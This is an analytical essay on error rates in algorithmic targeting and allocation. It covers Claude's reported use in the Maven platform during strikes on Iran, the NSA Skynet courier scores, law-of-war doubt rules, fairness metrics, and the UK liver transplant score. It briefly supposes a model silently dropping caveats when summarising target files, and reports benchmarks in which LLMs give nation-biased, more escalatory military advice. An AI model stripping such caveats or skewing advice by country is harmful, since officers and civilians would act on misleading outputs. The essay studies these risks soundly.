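The US military has put a language model into its targeting platform, Maven. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude was merged with Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The News, cited three people familiar with Maven who said that the platform, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and prioritise targets in Iran in real time. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says the military uses Claude to speed up target analysis and simulate battlefield scenarios.

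How much Claude itself contributes is disputed. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other components and makes them easier to use, but does not directly recommend targets. It says Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also says Claude should not be treated as the main driver of US targeting, though the two sources may not be independent, since Defense One's article uses a Forecast International diagram. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that the Pentagon did not answer questions about Maven's role in the war and that Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

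Even an interface can affect who is attacked. If an officer asks for every radar station in range and Claude turns the request into a database search, that search determines which entries the officer sees. Claude could also summarize an entry that reads "naval storage building, last checked 2016, verify before use" as "naval storage building". Claude would not have recommended a target, but the officer would no longer see the reasons to doubt the entry. There are no public figures on how often this happens in Maven.

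### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Two days before the war with Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, including Anthropic's, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops and would need safeguards that do not yet exist. He did not rule them out for good, and said they may prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

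The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", and threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the company kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. The government banned Anthropic hours before the bombing of Iran began. According to The Decoder, the military kept using Claude, reportedly because it had become too important to remove.

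Michael's complaint is about who should decide how the military uses AI. One can reasonably argue that elected governments should, and Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Michael does not address whether the models are reliable enough, and Amodei gives no error rates either. His statement still carries some weight because he was arguing against a use of his own company's product, with a $200 million contract at risk.

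The dispute also doesn't cover much of what the military already uses Claude for. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons, while Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. In his statement, he lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses and does not object to them. The statement therefore provides no evidence about whether Claude is reliable enough to help a person choose targets.

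### Advice that changes with the country

Researchers can test a model's military advice for bias by keeping a scenario the same and swapping the countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios written by experts. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and wants the resources in the disputed area. The model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to send in troops. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

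All seven models showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Those models are now old, and the results are harder to interpret than a missed asthma attack because the scenarios have no correct answers. Countries differ in their interests and military strength, so identical advice for all of them would not necessarily be unbiased. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing models with the UN Security Council's record. In one test, a model votes for each of the five permanent members on 66 resolutions that failed, and the researchers compare its votes with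 the real ones. Across five broadly similar tests, the four models made China and Russia look more opposed, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France more supportive, than the reference suggested.

The vote comparison is stronger evidence than some of the other tests. In one of those, the researchers told a model that a resolution had been vetoed, although it had passed, and asked which country was most likely to have vetoed it. The answers were mostly Russia, which the researchers count as bias. But if Russia had a 40% chance of being the one to veto each resolution and the other four countries had 15% each, the best answer would be Russia every time.

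A model that exaggerates a rival's opposition could mislead an officer who asks how the rival will respond to an offer. But neither benchmark includes questions about individual targets or tests the version of Claude used in Iran.

### Whether a model could catch what people miss

Language models could also prevent some deaths. Unlike software that only compares targets with a map, a model could read free text, such as another agency's notes or a local website in Persian, and flag anything that contradicts a target entry. At Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the target database, a system with access to both might have flagged the contradiction.

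Defense One says that Maven cross-references military databases with public sources to find targets, but gives no figures for how often this reveals reasons to doubt a target. The medical studies offer indirect support. The chatbots in Weilnhammer's study recognised 94% of psychiatric emergencies in messages that were typically more than 500 words long, and ChatGPT-5.5 identified every warning sign in 44 of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems. So models can often pick out the important facts in a page of text, but these studies did not test whether they notice when two records conflict.

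A model can also identify a problem and still give bad advice. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It may therefore be safer to have a model list the discrepancies in a target file than to ask it whether the target is valid. Neither approach would help in a case like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where every database had the same gap.

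An army could measure this ability by changing one detail, as the medical researchers did. It could take 500 target files that analysts have recently verified and add one contradictory fact to a copy of each, such as a school's web page that gives the building's address. The army could then calculate the model's sensitivity from the altered files and its false positive rate from the unaltered ones.

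## Why error rates weigh more when the outcome is a death

A system that screens millions of people can wrongly flag thousands of them even if its false positive rate is tiny. The harm depends on what happens to those people next.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The clearest public figures come from Skynet, the US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored phone users in Pakistan as possible couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 showing NSA analysts' test results. The analysts had records of about 55 million "selectors", which identify phones rather than people, and were looking for phones that behaved like those of seven known al-Qaeda couriers.

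To test a model, the analysts took one courier's phone out of the training data, trained the model on the other six and on phones chosen at random, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one. They did this for all seven. To count false positives, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%. Across all the phones, those rates give

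0.18% × 55,000,000 = 99,000 wrongly flagged

0.008% × 55,000,000 = 4,400 wrongly flagged

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* published the larger number. What share of all flags it represents depends on the base rate *r*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *q*. By Bayes' rule,

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + *q*(1 − *r*))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the term "base-rate trap" for what happens when *r* is very small. The number of real couriers in Pakistan is not public, so the table uses two guesses.

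| Real couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10.2% |

Even with 1,000 couriers and the better model, nine in ten flagged phones would belong to someone else. A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a certain number of suspicious attributes. Raising that number at first removes false positives very quickly while missing few real targets. Once it exceeds the number a real target typically matches, the system starts to miss real targets too, and the NSA's analysts had already accepted missing half of theirs.

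Both error rates are uncertain. A false positive rate of 0.008% in 100,000 phones is eight phones, a count so small that the number of false flags nationwide could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is based on seven couriers. The statistician Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA's method was "ridiculously optimistic". The fuller quotation in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* shows that he was objecting to testing a model on the records used to train it, if the NSA had done that. The analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing the model on that courier, so the objection does not apply to the miss rate. It could still apply to the false positive rate, because the slides do not make clear whether the same random phones were used for both training and testing.

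Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already NSA surveillance targets, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. This gave the analysts some reason for optimism, but it measures agreement with the NSA's existing list and doesn't show whether the other 479 phones were flagged correctly. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the top scorer probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Journalists who interview militants have travel and calling patterns much like those of couriers. The slide described Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and listed Al Jazeera as his employer.

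Nobody outside the US government knows what happened after a high score. Ars Technica suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of innocent people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that analysts used such scores as one source among several. The death toll fits that view better, since Ars Technica puts the total killed by drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at between 2,500 and 4,000, fewer than the phones the better model would have flagged wrongly. The analysts also called their results preliminary, and an agency that finds a courier has good reason to follow him to his superiors instead of killing him. A precision of 10% might be quite useful if a flag only meant that an analyst would look at someone's records, but it would be indefensible as grounds for a missile strike.

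### How sure is sure enough

A simple rule gives the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a true case, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of acting wrongly, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing a true case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, because it is a mistake only if the person is not a true case. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is better when

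(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a hospital considers a missed case of sepsis 19 times as bad as a needless check, it should check anyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If an army considers killing a civilian 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, it should strike only when the probability that the person is a fighter is above 19 / (19 + 1), or 95%. Even if both used identical software, they would need different thresholds, because a hospital that waited for 95% certainty would let patients die untreated and an army that struck at 5% would kill mostly civilians.

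A model's precision means little without knowing how much harm its false alarms and missed cases do. Only 12% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine were right, but a 12% risk is well above a 5% threshold, so low precision alone doesn't make it a bad model. Missing two-thirds of the patients with sepsis was a worse fault. For donor livers, hospitals have to compare patients with each other instead of using a fixed threshold, because giving a liver to the wrong patient can mean that another dies.

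By the same rule, an army that strikes when the probability that someone is a fighter reaches *p* is treating a civilian's death as *p* / (1 − *p*) times as bad as a missed fighter. At a threshold of 90%, the death counts as nine times as bad. If the army lowers the threshold to 60% on a day when it is short of targets, the ratio falls to 1.5. Lavender's reported 10% error rate was an average over a whole list, so the rate was probably higher among the people nearest the threshold. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, and Lavender's ratings from 1 to 100 may not have been probabilities at all. Even a model's own estimate of its accuracy can be far off, as with the US Air Force's missile finder, which had 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

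A correct strike can also kill bystanders. If that adds a cost *B* to each correct strike, the threshold becomes

*C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub> − *B*)

With the costs above and *B* at half the cost of missing a fighter, the required certainty rises from 95% to 97.4%. If *B* is as large as the cost of missing the fighter, no degree of certainty about his identity justifies the strike.

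Some lawyers distrust this way of thinking. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) criticises the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths below which some armies allow a strike without higher-level approval. She argues that using such numbers turns a moral and legal judgement into arithmetic and encourages commanders to see civilians as data points. She has a good case against letting a formula decide. But a commander who strikes while some doubt remains has accepted a trade-off, whether or not anyone writes it down, and other people can at least challenge a written ratio.

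### No appeal, and the same mistake every time

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting. When the act is a killing, this leaves out waiting, which is often the best option because an army can strike later but can't undo a strike. Suppose analysts are 96% sure that a man is a fighter, and the losses are again 19 for killing a man who isn't a fighter and 1 for letting a fighter go. Under the rule, the army would strike, because the expected loss is 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 from striking and 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 from letting him go. But if another day of watching would settle who he is, with a 10% chance of losing track of him, the expected loss from waiting is only about 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.10.

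Most other uses of such software leave some room for correction. Airlines in the European Union pass on passenger data that governments screen with algorithms. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that even extremely accurate screening is bound to produce many false positives, and it lists the right to an effective judicial remedy among the rights at risk. A traveller whom border police wrongly stop can at least try to seek a remedy in court.

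Delay can also do harm. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula, a retired US general, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Missing a case can cause irreversible harm, as when a patient goes untreated or a missile crew fires on a city. In medicine this usually favors acting early, since a needless blood test does little harm, but in targeting, both a mistaken strike and a missed target can kill people.

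A model can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case. If 100 analysts each have a 10% chance of mistaking a rescue worker's calls for a fighter's, and each reviews one rescue worker, they will misjudge about ten. If a second analyst independently reviews each of those ten, about one mistake will remain. A model that has learned to treat those calls as suspicious will get all 100 wrong, and running it again will give the same answer. People can also share a mistake, as the planners of the Belgrade embassy strike did, but their errors usually vary more than those of a single program.

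Repetition does have an advantage, because one correction to the model fixes every later case. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues that armies may not be able to avoid a first accident but can make repeats much less likely by reporting and analysing each accident. This works only if armies find out whom they killed. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) says the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

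Speed adds to the harm even if accuracy stays the same. An army that strikes 20 targets a day with a 10% error rate makes two mistakes a day. At 340 targets a day, Maven's reported pace in Iran, the same error rate would produce 34 mistakes. Keeping to two a day would require an error rate of about 0.6%. Dorsey cites a 2024 warning from the ICRC that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will cause civilian deaths faster and on a larger scale. Many of those deaths would not count as errors, since the software would be following the rules correctly.

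### What the law requires when there is doubt

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have ratified, though the United States has not. Attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. If they doubt whether a school, house or place of worship has a military use, they must presume that it doesn't.

The treaty gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, and governments have set different standards. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by two law professors at the US military academy at West Point, collects several of these standards. The UK applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which is close to the threshold rule stated in words.

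From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that any presumption of civilian status existed, arguing that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Since 2023, the manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The West Point professors objected that this goes further than the treaty, whose presumption applies only in cases of doubt, and worried that soldiers would hesitate. The US Department of Defense said the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

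A separate duty covers what attackers must do before they reach a conclusion. Under Article 57 of the protocol, they must "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reads "feasible" as a comparison between the civilian harm a precaution would prevent and its military cost, such as delay or a greater chance that real targets escape. He argues that the duty applies at every stage:

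- deciding which groups are lawful targets
- choosing how to classify people, for instance by software or by hand
- choosing the features that mark someone as a target
- classifying each person
- identifying and locating the person before the attack.

An army that checks each name on a list carefully may therefore still breach the duty if it built the list from careless features.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that the duty to verify concerns the specific person or object under attack. Someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to the ICRC, that the user of an autonomous weapon must complete verification before switching it on. The weapon has not yet found the particular object it will hit at that point, so in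 his view the duty continues until it does.

### Whether a percentage can satisfy a duty owed in each attack

Suppose nine of the ten men in a house are fighters. A soldier who shoots one at random has a 90% chance of killing a fighter, but he has verified nothing about the man he shot. A system's error rate, used alone, is the same kind of evidence, because it describes the list of targets as a whole and the duty to verify applies to each person on it.

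Nobody verifies anything with certainty. Informants and soldiers with binoculars are sometimes wrong, and armies rarely measure how often. According to Just Security, there is no particular reason for the law to treat a program like Skynet as inherently different from an informant. The important factors are how much weight people give the result and what other precautions they take. On this view, a measured error rate is an advantage, because an analyst can use it to judge how far to trust a score. Sari likewise counts assessing the reliability of information as part of verification.

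That seems right, but a list's accuracy rate can only inform verification, not replace it. The duty to verify depends on what further checks the attackers could feasibly have made. If a quick look at a man's file would show that he drives an ambulance, skipping the file breaches the duty even if the list is 99% accurate. Likewise, even if 99% of the US targets in Iran were correct, that would not excuse the strike on the school in Minab. Journalists identified the school as civilian from public sources, which suggests that checking was feasible, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

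When no further check is feasible, the rule of doubt applies, and a percentage can count against an attack. A 40% chance that a man is a civilian would almost certainly count as doubt, even "substantial doubt", while a 0.1% chance would trouble few governments. Between those figures, the answer depends on which country's military manual is used.

Even a system that never made a mistake might not identify lawful targets. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspicious network does not by itself make someone targetable. Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities. That depends mainly on their conduct, but phone records mostly show their contacts. Just Security also raises the concern that armies invest far more in tools that find targets than in tools that confirm people are civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military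 Domain* (2026) warns that protection "drifts downward" if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. That could happen without anyone changing the law if people came to see 90% as an ordinary level of certainty.

### People make mistakes too

Supporters of military AI can accept all of this and still argue that the alternative may be worse. Human planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any AI. If analysts working alone are wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and analysts with software are wrong about 60, then refusing the software means 40 more wrongful attacks, even if the human errors are more varied.

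The law may even support this argument. Wolf treats choosing the classification method with fewer false positives as a precaution in itself. In his example the slower, human method is more accurate, but the same reasoning would favour software if the software were more accurate. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites his own earlier case for using AI to improve compliance with the law of war, and Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to search chosen data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. Because a tool of this kind only adds reasons not to strike, it is much easier to defend than one that adds names to a target list.

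The argument is sound if the software makes fewer errors. But no public study appears to compare people and software on the same targets under the same rules. People did better than the software in Maven's 2024 recognition rates, though those are old and concern objects in images. A fair comparison would have to hold at least three things fixed.

The number of wrongful attacks depends on how many attacks are approved as well as on the error rate. If analysts alone can approve 200 targets with 10% errors, and software lets them approve 1,000 with 6% errors, wrongful attacks rise from 20 to 60 even though accuracy has improved. An army may argue that the additional 800 attacks were worth it, perhaps because they destroyed launchers that were firing on its cities, but it needs evidence for that beyond the lower error rate.

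The mix of targets must also match, because some kinds are much easier to identify than others. In this invented example, the software raises the error rate for both kinds of target, yet the overall rate falls by almost half.

| | Wrong without software | Wrong with software |
|---|---|---|
| Military sites | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Individual people | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
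| All targets | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

The improvement comes entirely from attacking more sites and fewer individuals. An army could have made that change without buying any software.

Finally, the rules of engagement must stay the same. These are the orders that tell forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force. Looser rules can increase civilian deaths even if the software doesn't change, and they can reduce the recorded error rate by widening the definition of a lawful target. The United States has changed its rules while expanding its use of AI. The Hill reported in 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased limits on air strikes and broadened the range of people whom US forces could target, which complicates interpreting casualty data from Somalia. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds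 that he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. A simple before-and-after comparison of civilian deaths could not separate the effect of these decisions from that of the software.

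## Who bears the errors, and what fairness would require

Even if software makes fewer mistakes than people do, its mistakes may fall more heavily on one group. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a system treats groups equally. In most real settings no system can pass all of them, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

### Three tests of fairness

For each person, *Y* is 1 if they are a true case and 0 if not, *F* is 1 if they are flagged and 0 if not, *S* is their score, and *G* is their group.

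- Equal error rates: a person who is not a true case has the same chance of a wrong flag in every group, and a true case has the same chance of going unflagged. P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*) and P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G*) do not depend on *G*.
- Equal precision: a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G*) does not depend on *G*.
- Calibration within groups: of the people who score 0.8, 80% are true cases in every group, and likewise for every other score. P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G*) = *s*.

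Different error measures matter to different people. A civilian has reason to care about the false positive rate for his group, which is how likely the system is to mistake a civilian like him for a fighter. An analyst reviewing a flagged name cares about precision, the share of flagged people who really are fighters. Calibration matters to whoever sets the threshold. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being a fighter in one group and 70% in another, then with a single threshold of 0.9, the risk of error at that score is three times as high in the second group.

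### Why the tests conflict

US courts use a score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists called it unfair because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for White ones. Its maker replied that its precision was about the same for both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both could be right, because the measures are tied together:

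FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the base rate, PPV the precision, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses. The identity follows from counting. Among *N* people there are *pN* true cases, and the system finds *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the total number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate.

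If two groups have different base rates, a system with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both must have different false positive rates. Suppose two districts, East and West, have 2,000 residents each. East has 400 fighters (20%) and West has 100 (5%). The system finds 80% of the fighters in each district.

| | East | West, with East's precision | West, with East's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
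| Fighters found | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 20 of 1,900 (1.1%) | 95 of 1,900 (5%) |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 46% |

If the system is equally precise in both districts, a civilian in East is almost five times as likely as one in West to be wrongly flagged. If its error rates are equal instead, more than half of the flags in West are wrong. The developers could keep both districts at 80% precision and a 1.1% false positive rate, but only by degrading the system in East until it found just 17% or so of the fighters there.

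Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate. Let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both averages are the same in each group. Then

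*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, so *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Better software eases the conflict by making fewer errors that could fall unequally on the two groups, but the conflict remains.

All these tests rely on the label being correct, so they can miss a bad one, such as cost used as a measure of illness. Both problems arise in allocating donor livers.

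### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

In March 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, had 781 patients on its liver transplant waiting list. Until 2018, it offered each liver to the transplant centre for the zone where the donor had died, and the centre generally chose the patient in greatest need. A working group set up in 2013 looked for the scheme that would lead to the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended ranking patients by how much each would benefit.

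When a liver becomes available, software now runs two survival models for each eligible patient. One predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, which the service calls need. The other predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver, which it calls utility. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score:

TBS = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

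According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and any tumours, and 6 facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death. The software ranks only patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. The offer goes to the highest-scoring patient, subject to blood group rules, and that patient's centre has 45 minutes to answer.

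Before the launch, the developers simulated the scheme on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that they compared ranking patients by need alone, by utility alone and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference resulted in the fewest deaths and the most years of life.

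Not every liver is allocated using the score. The most urgent patients come first. A random tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list go to patients with certain less common conditions, whom the service ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to a centre, which picks the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that in about 2,400 of some 6,600 transplants, the liver went to a patient selected using the score.

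### What a five-year window does to young patients

Neither model predicts more than five years ahead. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose this limit because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
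| Survival without a transplant | 2 years | 6 months |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 28 years | 11.5 years |
| Gain within five years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Gain within ten years | 8 years | 9.5 years |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much life but ranks lower. Doubling the window would not change the order, because the younger patient would come first only if the window exceeded 13.5 years.

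Real patients follow this pattern. Researchers calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, using representative synthetic data for the models' remaining inputs. For patients aged 60 or over, the median prediction was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 and 1,573 days. The median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

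Both predictions of survival with a transplant are close to the five-year maximum of 1,826 days, and they differ by only 26 days. The predictions of survival without one differ by 598 days. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant. This weakens the scheme's supposed main advantage over the old system, which was that it also considered survival after a transplant.

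The window may not be the model's only fault. The older and younger patients in Edinburgh had the same median severity on UKELD, the blood-test score that UK doctors used before 2018. Older people may die much sooner at the same severity, but waiting-list data are poor evidence of this, because doctors try to transplant the sickest patients quickly, and nobody then finds out how long those patients would have lived without a new liver. If the model has learned an error from such data, a longer window will not correct it.

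A longer window would not necessarily put the youngest adults first either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received a liver with patients who did not, over more than 12 years. The average gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These figures still stop at a cut-off, so they leave out some of what a 20-year-old gains, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the case for favouring the young is less simple than the invented pair suggests.

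In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group told the transplant service that capping survival at five years underestimated what younger people would gain. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score highly enough for priority, however ill they were. The service replied that people under 40 could receive a liver through the score, and that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, while 285 more had received one by other routes. Those figures show that the score did not shut out everyone under 40, but they don't show how long those 133 people waited or how many others were still waiting. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* reports, citing the BBC, that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

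### Fairer by one measure and less fair by another

After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Death rates evened out across age groups, and fewer people died in their first months on the list. The scheme made the list fairer if fairness means that everyone on it faces the same risk of death, but less fair if fairness means equal waits or weighing the years a patient stands to lose.

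A long wait is a harm in itself. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient who waited more than three years describes losing their job, income and social life. The organisations want the service to consider patients' quality of life while they wait. Narayanan and colleagues warn that schemes which adjust years of life for quality tend to rank disabled people lower. The organisations' proposal would have the opposite effect, because a poor quality of life while waiting would raise a patient's priority.

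Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. It is uncertain how much of the fall in deaths came from the score, because the service introduced the score and the national list at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from sending livers to regions that previously had too few for their sickest patients.

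The later figures are more mixed. Before 2018, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Of the patients who joined in 2023/24, 61% received a liver within a year, near the bottom of the scheme's 59–74% range. The pandemic disrupted some of this period. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

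### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

The models also predicted, implausibly, that liver cancer would lengthen the lives of patients with chronic liver disease. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave them liver cancer and changed nothing else. Their predicted survival without a transplant rose by a factor of about 2.1 with a small tumour and 1.5 with a large one, which made them less likely to be offered a liver. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list through death or deterioration (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

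Narayanan and colleagues trace this to the use of separate models, built from separate data, for patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. If so, the cancer model could have been right on average about people like them but badly wrong about someone with both a tumour and a failing liver. Checking calibration within groups would not reveal this, because it compares predictions with outcomes inside each group and does not test what would happen if the same patient moved from one group to the other. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* avoids this problem by fitting one model to all patients.

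Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, transplant clinicians in Leeds and London, answered the criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). One of them, Varuna Aluvihare, belonged to the transplant service's core group on liver policy. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argue that young cancer patients have more stable livers, that these patients do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The risk of recurrence is a respectable reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it belongs in the model of survival after a transplant. It cannot explain why a tumour should help someone survive without a transplant.

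The service introduced new estimates for the models in October 2022, five months before Attia's letter appeared, and Narayanan and colleagues say this revision corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 the service also set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

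A larger redesign is under way. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to a draft of the official review, lists some of the recommendations. The new scheme would rank patients by need, using more than blood tests, and would stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get a tool for calculating their own score and a way to appeal. The service has finished the review and appointed two people to lead the changes, according to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*. It has also agreed to change an age rule after complaints that children waited five times as long as adults for a heart. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donors' hearts (The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026)).

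Taking age out of the liver score also has a drawback. If older patients do die sooner at the same severity, they will get fewer livers under a score that ignores age, and more of them will die waiting. The gap in death rates that the current scheme closed could then reopen.

### Equal error rates in war

Because livers are scarce, the transplant service must decide who goes without, but no similar scarcity forces an army to distribute wrongful killings among civilians. The aim therefore cannot be to spread those killings evenly.

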